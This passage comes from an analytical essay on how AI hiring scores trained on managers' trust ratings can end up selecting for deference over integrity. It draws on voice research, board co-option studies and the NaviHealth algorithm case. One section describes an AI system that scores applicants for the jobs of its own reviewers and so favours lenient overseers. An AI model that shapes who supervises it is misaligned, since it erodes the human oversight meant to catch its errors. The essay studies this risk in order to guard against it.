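The challenge may not have caused the low rating, because people who are bad at their jobs may complain more or suggest bad ideas. Burris therefore ran an experiment in which 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged a plan or supported it. They rated the challenger as a poorer performer, less loyal and more threatening, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In a second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates played staff with different jobs at a bookshop chain and planned the stock for a new music department. Challengers again got lower performance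 ratings, and their leaders were less likely to endorse their suggestions.

The finding about loyalty is particularly relevant to a label such as "trusted", because a manager choosing someone for sensitive work would naturally look for loyalty. Telling a manager that a plan will fail can be an act of loyalty to the company, but participants seem to have taken the objection as a lack of loyalty.

Smith, Dennerlein and colleagues (2025) studied which employees their leaders *empower* with more authority and independence, which is even closer to trust. North Carolina State University's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* describes their two studies. In the first, 143 managers in China who were taking professional MBAs, and employees who worked for them, completed three surveys over six weeks, giving 315 leader-follower pairs. In the second, 528 American adults imagined that they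 were corporate leaders and read one of six randomly assigned descriptions of an employee.

In both countries, leaders gave less power to employees who challenged them and more to those who supported them. They tended to see challengers as a threat to their leadership and supporters as sharing their goals.

However, leaders did not feel threatened by a challenger who also helped them a great deal, for example by taking on some of their work when they were overloaded. Kirkman, one of the researchers, advises employees to be helpful first, so that they can raise concerns without fear of the consequences.

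This exception may arise because helping shows the leader that the employee is committed to the work and isn't objecting out of spite, in which case the leader is using sensible evidence. Or helping may show that the employee is on the leader's side, which would mean that only people who have already proved their personal loyalty are free to disagree. The second explanation remains possible because the employees in these studies were helping the leader. It would be useful to know whether helping a colleague or a customer gives the same protection.

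The auditor might have a harder time than the employees in these studies. Staying late to help the finance director with a budget could win her some goodwill when she criticises a new expenses form, but it seems less likely to protect her when she reports him to the board.

### When speaking up helps

Findings are mixed on whether speaking up improves an employee's standing. *How Should We Speak*, by Cheung and Liu, cites a study by Whiting, Podsakoff and Pierce (2008) in which supervisors saw people who spoke up as better performers, and an earlier one by Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) in which speaking up seemed to slow people's careers. The results may conflict because researchers had treated all kinds of speaking up as the same thing.

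Cheung and Liu used a distinction that overlaps with the one between challenging and supportive voice. *Promotive voice* suggests an improvement, such as a new work schedule that would raise productivity. *Prohibitive voice* warns about something harmful, such as the team not being productive enough. Both can challenge the status quo, but a warning also implies that somebody, possibly the supervisor, has made a mistake.

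In one experiment, 99 undergraduates imagined managing new bus routes for a transport company. Shortly before the launch, an employee either made a suggestion or raised a concern. On a seven-point scale, students rated the performance of the employee who made a suggestion at 5.47 on average, compared with 5.00 for the one who raised a concern, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also liked the employee who made a suggestion more, 5.07 against 4.52.

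In another scenario, about a student charity event, the employee who made a suggestion again got a higher performance rating, but the students liked both employees about equally. Whether the employee spoke alone or on behalf of a group made no clear difference to the ratings.

These students were not managers and had nothing at stake. The experiment also had no employee who kept quiet, so it can't show that raising a concern is worse than saying nothing. Even the employee who warned about a problem was rated above the middle of the scale. Burris's comparison between challenging and supportive voice also leaves out silence, and a challenger can do worse than a colleague who praises the plan but still do better than one who says nothing.

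The findings fit together reasonably well if superiors like suggestions and dislike being told that they are wrong. In an ordinary meeting, an employee can often turn a warning into a suggestion, and it is sensible to do so. This doesn't help the auditor much, because if she proposed a better way of counting sales next year, this year's accounts would still be false. Her duty is to say that something is wrong, and superiors respond worst to that kind of voice.

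None of these studies covered reports of fraud, so applying their findings to her case is an inference. Managers might respect an employee who exposes a serious crime more than one who complains about bus routes. They might also retaliate more harshly, since they have more to lose.

### Close relationships and silence

According to a 2019 account by the University of Notre Dame, Hurst, MacMillan and colleagues gave scenarios to 214 employees, who chose whether to raise a concern or point out an opportunity. Employees who had good relationships with their leaders were less likely to raise concerns, perhaps because they had more to lose. The researchers had expected the opposite. Employees of higher rank were more likely to raise concerns, as were those who tended to focus on risks.

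The researchers then wrote messages about the same scenarios and told 55 leaders that the messages came from two of their employees. Each leader divided 100 points between the two messages according to how interested they were in reading them. Leaders were no more receptive to concerns from employees they felt close to, but they were more accepting of concerns from high-ranking employees with whom they did not have a strong relationship.

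The label "trusted" may therefore be linked with silence in two ways. Burris's and Smith's teams found that superiors think less of people who challenge them, and Hurst's team found that people who are already close to a superior hold back. An employer's records would look the same in both cases, because the people nearest the boss would have raised fewer objections. Even a manager who never punished disagreement could end up with a trusted group that seldom disagreed.

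The label "trusted" might mean something different for a department head than for a new trainee. If senior employees speak up more and leaders accept it from them, records that include many senior people may show trusted staff raising plenty of concerns. Hurst points out that junior employees may know things their managers don't, such as what customers think.

Asking managers might not reveal any of this. Only about a third of the managers in the study said they preferred positively framed messages, and they generally considered themselves open to all kinds of input. Most employees thought it was important to put things positively to a manager, and the managers seemed unaware of how differently their staff saw it.

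Liking probably affects the records too. Cheung and Liu cite a meta-analysis by Sutton and colleagues (2013) that found substantial overlap between how much raters liked someone and how highly they rated that person's performance. Some of that overlap isn't bias, because people naturally like colleagues who do good work. But it makes a rating harder to interpret when the employee has recently told the rater something unpleasant.

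### Definitions that include allegiance or respect

Some organisations define a trustworthy person partly by allegiance or respect. The US government's guidelines for access to classified information, in the version that took effect in June 2017, list 13 areas of concern. The first is allegiance to the United States, and others include foreign ties, debts, drug use and criminal conduct.

Allegiance in these guidelines means allegiance to the country. Acts such as espionage, sabotage and sedition are reasons to doubt it, and a dispute with a superior is not. But the guideline on personal conduct groups dishonesty with unwillingness to follow rules, and its examples include disruptive behaviour at work. Officials are supposed to weigh everything known about the person, but the final record is only "granted" or "denied", so it doesn't show whether they were worried about lies, debts or a habit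 of arguing with instructions.

Predictim, a Californian start-up, made respect part of its score more openly. It sold parents automated assessments of babysitters based on the sitters' social media posts, though being on sale does not mean the assessments were accurate. The Washington Post reported in November 2018 that the ratings covered drug abuse and bullying, but also being "disrespectful" and having a "bad attitude". One sitter received a slightly raised risk rating for attitude without any explanation. Facebook and Twitter soon restricted the company's access to their users' posts.

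It is reasonable to ask whom a sitter's bad attitude is directed at, because a sitter who swears at friends online may be gentle with children, and one who is polite to every adult may not be. A parent might still prefer the polite sitter, and could easily mistake that preference for a judgment about safety.

The clearest attempt to measure loyalty itself was announced but not shown to work. In July 2022, a state-backed research institute in Hefei, China, publicised a system that it said used facial expressions and brain waves to assess how receptive Communist Party members were to political education. The institute removed the announcement after criticism. The claim shows interest in measuring party loyalty by machine, but it is not evidence that the system could tell a loyal member from one who had learned to look attentive.

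## How a trustworthiness score can become a deference score

The institute in Hefei set out to measure loyalty. An employer could select for something similar by accident if managers trust people partly for agreeing with them and a model detects agreeable people more easily than honest ones. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this in a hiring model that an employer uses, and some steps of the argument have much better support than others.

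| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Managers think better of people who agree with them | Shown for ratings of performance and loyalty and for decisions about whom to empower; plausible for the label "trusted" |
| Applications reveal deference better than integrity | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| A model trained on the managers' ratings selects more for deference than for integrity | Shown by arithmetic, if deference is sufficiently easier to detect |
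| The people it selects become raters and value deference more | Conjectural |
| The usual checks miss the change | Shown by arithmetic, if the employer checks the score only against ratings |

### Why agreement pays

In the studies of challenging and supportive voice by Burris and by Smith's team, managers might simply have disliked criticism. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) used a mathematical model to show that a firm that judges its workers subjectively can end up rewarding agreement even if its managers aren't vain, merely because it needs to get its workers to work hard.

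The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to know a number, such as the best value for some part of a design. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by paying more when the employee's estimate is close to the boss's own.

This works as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, because the best way to match the boss's estimate is then to get close to the truth. But suppose an analyst estimates from her research that a product will sell 90,000 units, and guesses from a remark over lunch that her director expects 110,000. The typical error is 10,000 for her research, 20,000 for the director's opinion, and about 22,000 for her guess about that opinion. If these errors are independent and she knows nothing else,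 her best estimate of sales is 92,000, since the director's opinion also contains some information. Her best estimate of the director's figure is 100,000. If her bonus depends on matching the director, she will report 100,000, which gives her research half the weight in the report instead of nine-tenths.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, so that workers have less reason to be dishonest. Closer supervision of managers may not help either. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, list the creation of yes-men among the problems with directly monitoring supervisors' decisions.

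Hanson thinks the model misses that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, whereas a boss who wanted independent estimates would hide their own opinion for as long as possible. He suggests that they do so because their own bosses judge them in the same way, and a manager looks incompetent if their whole team disagrees with them. If so, managers at several levels benefit from a record of agreement. Hanson has no data to test this explanation.

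The kind of information a firm has also matters. Prat distinguishes seeing what an agent does from seeing the consequences, and shows that seeing the agent's actions can encourage conformism and make it harder to tell good agents from bad ones. Most appraisals probably include a lot of information about actions. A finance director sees every objection an auditor raises, but may never learn which ones prevented false accounts.

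Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by contrast, offers a theory of why employees might disobey. People have a good reason to follow instructions, because an instruction contains information. But if only the employee knows how accurate their own information is, they may disobey to look talented. Where this works, ratings would reward defiance. So we can't determine from theory alone what a given employer's records reward, although the voice experiments suggest that agreement is usually safer.

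### Two traits and one rating

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect once a model learns from it. In this invented example, integrity and deference are unrelated, each follows a bell curve, and each has a variance of 1. Managers rate how far they trust each employee:

trust rating = 0.8 × integrity + 0.4 × deference + noise

The rating also has a total variance of 1, so squaring the weights gives each trait's share of the variation. Integrity accounts for 64%, deference for 16% and noise for the other 20%. These are good managers by most standards, since integrity accounts for four times as much of the variation as deference.

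Now suppose the information in a job application reveals 10% of the variation in integrity and 60% of the variation in deference, and that the clues to one trait say nothing about the other. The best possible model predicts each trait from the clues and combines the predictions using the managers' weights. The variance of its score is

0.64 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.16

The square root of this is 0.40, which is also the score's validity coefficient. Its correlation with each trait is the managers' weight, times the share of the trait that the features reveal, divided by the validity coefficient:

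integrity: 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.20

deference: 0.4 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 0.60

The managers cared twice as much about integrity as about deference, but the score is three times as strongly related to deference as to integrity. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the employer hires the tenth of applicants with the highest scores, they will therefore average about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean in deference and 0.35 in integrity. If it could have hired the top tenth by the managers' ratings instead, they would have averaged 0.70 in deference and 1.40 in integrity.

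A manager who reads the model's documentation would find nothing wrong, because the model predicts the trust rating, as the employer asked, and does so as well as anyone could from these applications. It relies on deference because that is the part of the rating that can be predicted from the applications.

With these weights, the score favours deference whenever the features reveal more than twice as large a share of deference as of integrity. Nobody has measured either share, but there is some reason to expect them to differ. Deference may show in the tone of a cover letter, in a reference from a former boss or in how an applicant responds when an interviewer says something foolish. Integrity shows mainly when someone has a reason to be dishonest, and few applications describe how the person acted in such a situation.

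But 60% is a very generous figure for any personality trait. If the features revealed 30% of the variation in deference, the score would correlate 0.36 with deference and 0.24 with integrity. At 20% the two correlations would be equal. The example shows that the reversal is possible, and an employer would need good independent measures of both traits to find out whether it had happened.

### When the people selected become the raters

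Some of the people hired this way will become managers and rate the next group. Suppose they weight integrity and deference equally, at 0.6 each, with enough noise to keep the total variance at 1. The employer trains a new model on their ratings and uses it on new applicants with the same features.

| | First raters | Next raters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on integrity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weight on deference | 0.4 | 0.6 |
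| Validity coefficient | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Score's correlation with integrity | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Score's correlation with deference | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Top tenth's average integrity | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Top tenth's average deference | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Share of top tenth with below-average integrity | 36% | 42% |

The new model has higher validity, the employer's usual measure, because the raters now put more weight on the trait that the features reveal well, which makes their ratings easier to predict. The employer would have to calculate the validity coefficient from the people it hired, whose scores are all high, so without a correction it would see a smaller rise, from about 0.18 to 0.23. Either rise would look like progress to anyone who didn't know that the ratings had changed meaning.

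The change in the raters' weights is the most speculative part of the argument. Deferring to a boss is different from wanting deference from one's own staff. Someone who got ahead by agreeing with people may recognise the trick in others and discount it. A deferential manager may also rate people however senior management wants, so if the person at the top values candour, deferential managers could spread candour instead. The change is most likely where senior managers already like agreement, or where people prefer others who resemble them.

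### Why the employer might not notice

Checking the score against new ratings can't reveal the drift, because the ratings drifted too. The employer can't rely on complaints either, because most of the people who might have objected never joined the company and had no chance to show whether their objections were sound. In the example, half of the applicants are less deferential than average, compared with only about 10% of the people the first model selects and 5% of those the second selects.

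The few who do join and object may get low ratings, miss a promotion or leave. Their records then become examples of failure in the next model's training data. If Collier's medical school had trained a model on its "trusted" lecturers in 1987, the model would have learned from his record to screen out people who report discrimination. As the number of objections falls, senior managers may reasonably believe that the company has fewer problems.

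Managers may not notice when they are being flattered. In research described by the University of Michigan, people who won board appointments and seats on influential committees were more likely to have prepared mentally before meeting a high-status colleague. The preparation made them like and admire the colleague more just before the meeting. The colleagues rated them as highly likeable and apparently never felt the conversations were insincere.

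### Overseers chosen by the people they oversee

Company boards provide some of the best evidence on what happens when people influence who oversees them. A board is meant to watch the chief executive and dismiss one who does badly, but chief executives often have a say in who joins the board.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared companies by how involved the chief executive was in choosing directors. When the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or there was no such committee, companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Share prices also responded less favourably to the appointment of an independent director if the chief executive had been involved. Shivdasani and Yermack thought that chief executives might use their involvement to reduce pressure from active monitoring,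 but also found that companies had recently begun removing chief executives from the process.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, went on to examine what boards did. They used data on large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010, and defined *co-option* as

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office / all directors

Co-option averaged 0.47. As it rose, boards became less likely to force out the chief executive for poor performance. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between poor performance and dismissal by about two-thirds. For example, if a terrible year would otherwise have raised the chance of dismissal by three percentage points, it would have raised it by only about one. Chief executives whose boards were more co-opted also earned more, without a correspondingly closer link between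 their pay and the company's performance, and their companies invested more.

Once the analysis included co-option, the overall share of independent directors did little to explain any of these outcomes. Independent directors who joined under the current chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, and those who joined earlier with stronger monitoring.

Perhaps successful chief executives stay longer, and so have both more co-opted boards and safer jobs. Coles and colleagues got similar results from a version of their measure that removed the effect of the chief executive's time in office. They also used new stock exchange rules from 2002 that required most directors to be independent. Companies that didn't yet comply appointed new independent directors, so a larger share of their directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to watch. This increase in co-option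 was unrelated to the chief executive's performance, and the results still broadly held.

The measure counts every director appointed after the chief executive took office, including any the chief executive opposed, and it doesn't measure deference. Coles and colleagues also counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60, which must misclassify some people. But the co-option study suggests that overseers with the right formal qualifications can be less effective because of how they got the job.

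In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) studied deferential behaviour directly. They surveyed managers and chief executives at large American companies about ingratiation, meaning flattery, agreeing with someone's opinions and doing them personal favours. The main analysis covered 1,478 pairs, each matching a manager who had no outside board seat with a board on which that manager's chief executive sat.

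A manager who challenged the chief executive on strategy one time fewer in a year than average, paid two more compliments and did one more favour was 64% more likely than the average manager to get a seat on that board. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance would become about 8%. The chief executive's recommendation seemed to explain much of the effect.

Ingratiation had no clear association with appointments to boards with no connection to the chief executive. If ingratiating managers had simply been better candidates, they should have done well with those boards too, so they more likely benefited from the chief executive's favour than from greater ability. This doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the chief executive knowing which managers were good and liking them for it.

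In a later survey by the same researchers, summarised by Emerald Publishing, 760 outside directors at 300 companies described how they had behaved towards fellow directors and management. Over the next two years, 169 of them got at least one seat on another board where a fellow director was chief executive or helped choose directors. Those who had monitored or controlled management more were less likely to get such a seat. A little more ingratiation raised the chance by over 70%, while advising management seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30%. Serving on the board of a successful company had little or no effect.

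Here people lose future appointments for exercising oversight. By contrast, the Kellogg School of Management (2010) reported that subtle flattery and agreement made executives more likely to win board appointments at other companies.

Westphal and Stern also offer a version of the argument about successive raters. They found that ingratiation helped women, ethnic minorities and managers without elite backgrounds get board seats more than it helped others. They suggest that managers from these groups usually have to be especially deferential to get a seat at all. Their arrival may therefore preserve or even strengthen boards' strong norm of deferring to the chief executive, which many researchers had expected to weaken as boards became more diverse.

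None of these studies involved a screening model or followed a board through several generations of directors to see whether each was more deferential than the last. Chief executives also have an obvious interest in weak oversight that an ordinary hiring model lacks.

### An AI system that screens its own supervisors

An AI system could end up with lenient supervisors even if it has no preference about who supervises it. Suppose a company uses AI to recommend decisions on insurance claims and employs people to review the recommendations. The company then trains the same system, or a similar one, to score applicants for the reviewers' jobs, using past reviewers the company considered reliable as examples. If the company judged reliability partly by how often reviewers agreed with the AI, the score would favour applicants who seem likely to agree with the AI.

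*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the choice of overseers as part of the system's design. Under the framework, organisations should describe who the overseers are, what they can do and what their duties are. In its hiring example, a hiring manager judges whether each applicant's AI evaluation is adequate to use, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are fairness issues. If an AI score helps choose these people, the system affects the quality of its own oversight.

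According to *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025), oversight depends on people's motives, awareness and ability to recognise when a situation calls for ethical judgment, as well as on formal points where a person can intervene. The article's argument is more general, but it supports the worry about selection. A company could keep every checkpoint and still lose much of its oversight by staffing them with people who rarely object.

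The numbers below are for two imaginary reviewers who each handle 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them correct. One accepts everything, while the other catches 60 of the 100 errors but overrules 20 correct recommendations.

| | Accepts everything | Checks and sometimes overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 900 | 880 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 0 | 20 |
| Errors accepted | 100 | 40 |
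| Errors overruled | 0 | 60 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 92% |
| Final decisions that are right | 90% | 94% |

A company that knows which decisions were right will prefer a reviewer who checks the AI's recommendations to one who accepts them without checking. If it only knows how often each reviewer agreed with the AI, it may record the one who doesn't check as more reliable. The reviewer who checks will also work more slowly and cause more arguments, both of which are easy to record.

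But agreement isn't always a bad measure. If the AI were right 990 times in 1,000 and the checker still caught the same share of its errors and overruled the same share of its correct recommendations, about 97.4% of her final decisions would be right, compared with 99% for the reviewer who accepted everything. Someone who often overrules a very accurate system may do harm, and the recruiters in Cowgill's experiment made better choices when they followed the model. A company might still want the checker if the AI's rare errors are serious enough, but it couldn't learn how serious they are from either reviewer's agreement rate.

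The preference could also arise without any records of past reviewers. Xu and colleagues found that general language models tend to favour writing like their own. A model that reads applicants' written answers may therefore favour people who already rely on similar models. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* varies candidates' stated trust in AI. This method can test more directly whether a model prefers certain attitudes to AI, but not whether the people it chooses make worse supervisors.

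### The closest case in use

The nearest thing to a real example comes from American health insurance, not hiring. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group that manages nursing home care for insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with people in a database of six million. Case managers gather the records, run the algorithm and decide whether to press for more care or recommend ending payment. A physician at the company makes the final decision.

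According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and in 2023 it tightened the target to 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

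Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told the reporters that NaviHealth had fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. Her case shows how an employer could record "poor performance" for someone who believed her patients needed more time. It doesn't prove that NaviHealth fired her for disagreeing with an algorithm, because she had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to having too many patients.

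UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth used the tool, or encouraged employees to use it, to deny care. It said medical directors made those decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that it considered many factors in assessing employees. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data and that missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

More evidence may emerge from the lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the companies to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make these recommendations. The court also ordered them to identify the members of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board and produce the board's documents on the oversight of nH Predict.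 It did not decide whether the algorithm had determined anyone's coverage, and it rejected a request for every NaviHealth employee's disciplinary records.

If the former employees are right, NaviHealth was recording agreement with an algorithm as good performance. The target would also have made the algorithm look more accurate, because case managers who sent patients home on the predicted day made its predictions come true. A screening model trained on those appraisals would learn to give higher scores to people who keep to the schedule. There is no report that NaviHealth built such a model, so the case supports the step from agreement to a good appraisal but doesn't test the later steps.

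### Where the argument could fail

The example assumed that integrity and deference are unrelated. They may well be correlated, since a conscientious person might be both honest and inclined to follow instructions. Suppose their correlation is 0.3, and the features predict 60% of the variation in deference and 10% of the variation in integrity that is unrelated to deference. With the first managers' weights, the score's correlation with integrity rises from 0.20 to 0.34, because deferential people tend to be more honest. Its correlation with deference also rises, to 0.70. If the correlation between the traits were −0.3, the score's correlation would be 0.16 with integrity and 0.35 with deference.

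A positive correlation would therefore weaken the objection to a trust score for many jobs, but less so for a job such as auditing, where people who are honest *because* they follow instructions may be the wrong ones to rely on.

Other jobs do need compliance. A hospital pharmacist who improvises doses is dangerous, and so is a signal operator who treats safety procedures as optional. An employer may reasonably select people who follow rules for such work, but it should check whether its ratings reward obeying the rules or obeying the supervisor. A pharmacist who follows the dosing rules may have to refuse a doctor's instruction.

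The argument is weakest where the employer has an objective outcome. If the label in the example depended on integrity with a weight of 0.8 and not at all on deference, the best model's score would correlate at 0.32 with integrity and zero with deference. But its validity coefficient would be only 0.25, because the features contain so little information about integrity. An employer that compared the two models by validity alone would choose the one trained on trust ratings, which has a coefficient of 0.40, even though it predicts integrity less well.

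Objective outcomes also help only if they influence someone's decision. The boards that Coles and colleagues studied could see their companies' performance, but the more co-opted ones reacted less to bad results. Putting outcomes directly into the training data avoids this problem, as long as the people who choose and interpret them were not themselves selected for agreement.

Finally, applicants can fake either trait. Anyone can write that they value honesty, which is one reason to expect applications to reveal little about it. If many applicants also pretend to be deferential, the features will be a weaker sign of real deference than they are in the example, and some of the people selected might turn out to be quite independent on the job.

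How much this helps depends on how long the pretence lasts. Westphal and Stern cite research suggesting that people who ingratiate themselves with superiors in one setting tend to do it in others. An auditor who privately disagrees with the finance director, but keeps agreeing aloud because her next promotion depends on it, will get the same trust rating as one who sincerely defers to him, and neither will report the false accounts.

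## Checks and repairs, and what the law requires

An employer can try to repair a screening model by changing its features, its training, its labels, or the set of people whose outcomes the employer sees. Most evidence on these repairs concerns gaps by race and sex, which are fairly easy to measure. The employer would need a way to detect a problem with deference before trying to repair it.

### Removing suspect questions

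Employers delete features to stop a model from inferring a hidden trait. Redundant encoding often defeats this, but one well-documented attempt had some success. Van Rijn reports that Gandy and colleagues removed 20 of the 64 questions from the questionnaire for entry-level US government jobs, on which black and white employees' scores had differed by 0.34 standard deviations. The table gives the gaps before and after, in standard deviations, and the impact ratios they would produce if each group's scores followed a bell curve and 20% of the higher-scoring group passed the cut-off.

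| Groups compared | Gap before | Gap after | Impact ratio before | Impact ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Men and women | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The change reduced the questionnaire's validity only slightly, from .33 to .32, but the black-white ratio would still be well below 0.8.

Removing questions may have had little effect on validity because biodata questions overlap. OPM later cut the biodata part of its examination for these jobs from 112 questions to 46, with minimal effects on validity and adverse impact (some questions in both versions were unscored). But the overlap also limits how much removing questions can reduce adverse impact. If removing 66 questions barely changes it, the remaining ones probably carry much the same information about group membership. In the earlier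 example of 20 verbs that men use more often than women, if ten were deleted, the average man's use of the other ten would still give odds of 27 to 1 that he is a man.

Removing questions can reduce predictive accuracy more in other cases. England found that many questions employers would now consider discriminatory or invasive were highly predictive across a variety of occupations. Van Rijn advises against two alternatives to removal. One is to balance questions that hurt one group with questions that hurt another, which may leave offensive items on the form. The other is to use separate scoring keys for each group, which would probably violate the 1991 Civil Rights Act's ban on adjusting scores by group.

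Gandy's team could calculate these gaps because it had data on the employees' race and sex. Employers have no such data on deference, so they can't tell which questions to remove.

### Penalties and erasure

A developer can instead keep the features and penalise the model for treating groups differently. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

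where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller difference. Constraints of this general kind don't always hold up in use, as the gaps at some pymetrics positions showed. They also work only on differences that somebody has thought to measure.

Even if an employer could measure deference and remove all of it from the trust score in the earlier example, it might reject the repair. The repaired score would predict integrity better, but its validity coefficient would be lower.

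The easiest repair for a language model is an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that such instructions work in simple tests but not in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from IT workers, varied the names, and added one of four warnings against bias. In the simple tests, the racial gap in interview recommendations was about two percentage points or less for all four open models. When the researchers added details that an employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured black over white applicants and women over men.

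Asking models to reason before they answered removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer therefore can't rule out bias by reading a model's explanations.

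*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure with prompts and résumés in Japanese. All five models favoured women, even when instructed to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the open models internally. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, roughly a scale along which the activations vary with race. If the averages are at 3 and 1 on this scale, the method moves every applicant to the midpoint, 2:

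new activations = old activations − (position on the scale − midpoint) × direction

The rest of each activation stays the same. The researchers did this throughout the text and in every layer of the model, and they used another scale for sex.

The edit reduced gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to under one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. One edit can therefore correct for several proxies at once, which deleting words can't do.

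The edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The test doesn't measure whether they still choose the better candidate, which matters more to an employer. The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer could use it on an open model that it runs itself, but not on a closed model that it rents.

Researchers could look for a direction for deference in the same way, by comparing applications from people who defer with those from people who don't. The edit might also erase tact or willingness to cooperate, which employers have good reason to want.

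### Changing the labels

If managers keep giving higher trust ratings to people who agree with them, every new round of training will reward the features that reveal agreement. Adding raters would help only if they want different things from the employee.

In the trust example, managers' ratings give integrity a weight of 0.8 and deference a weight of 0.4. Averaging the ratings of four such managers would reduce random error but leave those weights unchanged, and the best model's score would still correlate 0.20 with integrity and 0.60 with deference. The employer could instead average one manager's rating with ratings from a colleague in another team, a client and a junior member of staff. If these three give integrity the same weight as the manager does and give deference no weight, the average weight on deference falls to 0.1. The score's correlation with integrity then rises to 0.30,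 and its correlation with deference falls to 0.23.

Real colleagues and clients have their own preferences and may not know whether someone handled money honestly. They would also have to rate people separately, since anyone who sees the manager's rating may copy it.

Some outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the employee. For example, an employer of auditors could count how often outside accountants later had to correct accounts each auditor had approved. Such records can take years to build up, and they exist for only some jobs.

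An employer could also check who was right in old disagreements. When an employee formally objects to something, a person outside her chain of command would write down what she claimed and what evidence would settle it. A year later, an outside reviewer would mark the objection as justified, mistaken or unresolved, based on what the employee could have known when she objected. If it was justified, the employer could leave the ratings her manager gave her after the objection out of the next model's training data.

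A successful objection may leave no evidence that it was needed. If the finance director backs down, the accounts are never false, and a reviewer may conclude that the auditor had no reason to worry. If 2% of 1,000 employees object each year and the reviewer can settle half of the disputes, the employer also gets only ten usable cases a year, which is far too few to train a model but could help to test one. The argument for such reviews is based on reasoning rather than results from employers that have tried them.

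### Hiring some people at random

Better labels still describe only the people an employer hires. If the employer also hires a few randomly chosen applicants its model rejects, it can find out whether the model underrates the people it rejects.

Suppose an employer hires 200 people a year and picks ten of them at random from rejected applicants who meet the basic requirements. The model predicts that 30% of these applicants would succeed, but the true figure is 50%. If 70% of the applicants the model selects succeed, the employer gives up two successful hires a year on average. It would need about 43 random hires, which would take more than four years, for an 80% chance of statistically significant evidence that the model's prediction is wrong.

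Random interviews are cheaper, and the evidence for giving rejected applicants another chance is better at that stage. Cowgill's coin toss showed that many applicants recruiters would have rejected could pass the company's interviews, and the estimates for exploration at Li and colleagues' company were similarly good. But an interview result measures only the interviewers' opinion.

Random hiring has the same limitation if managers supply the labels, since a randomly hired employee who contradicts a manager may get a poor rating. The employer therefore needs at least one outcome that the manager doesn't control. It should also avoid telling managers which employees were hired at random, because they might watch those employees more closely or coach them less.

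Some hiring mistakes are too dangerous to risk for better data. A hospital wouldn't hire rejected anaesthetists at random. A bank could limit its randomly chosen recruits' access to money at first, although that would also give them fewer chances to show that they are honest.

### A paired test for deference

An employer could test directly for deference by inventing pairs of applicants who are equally honest but differ in whether they opposed a superior. This proposal is adapted from the experiments that change one detail in a résumé.

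Honesty is difficult to keep equal between applicants, because someone who reported false accounts over her boss's objections has shown honesty in a way that someone with an uneventful career has not. In both applications, the applicant should therefore discover the same error and report it to the same people. The employer could write four versions of each application.

| Version | What the application describes |
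|---|---|
| Agreement | The applicant found next year's sales in this year's accounts. The finance director agreed that she should tell the board, and outside accountants confirmed the error. |
| Justified opposition | She found the same error. The director told her to leave it, but she told the board, and outside accountants confirmed the error. |
| Mistaken opposition | She told the board against the director's wishes, and outside accountants found that the director was right. |
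| No incident | She did the same job, and nothing unusual happened. |

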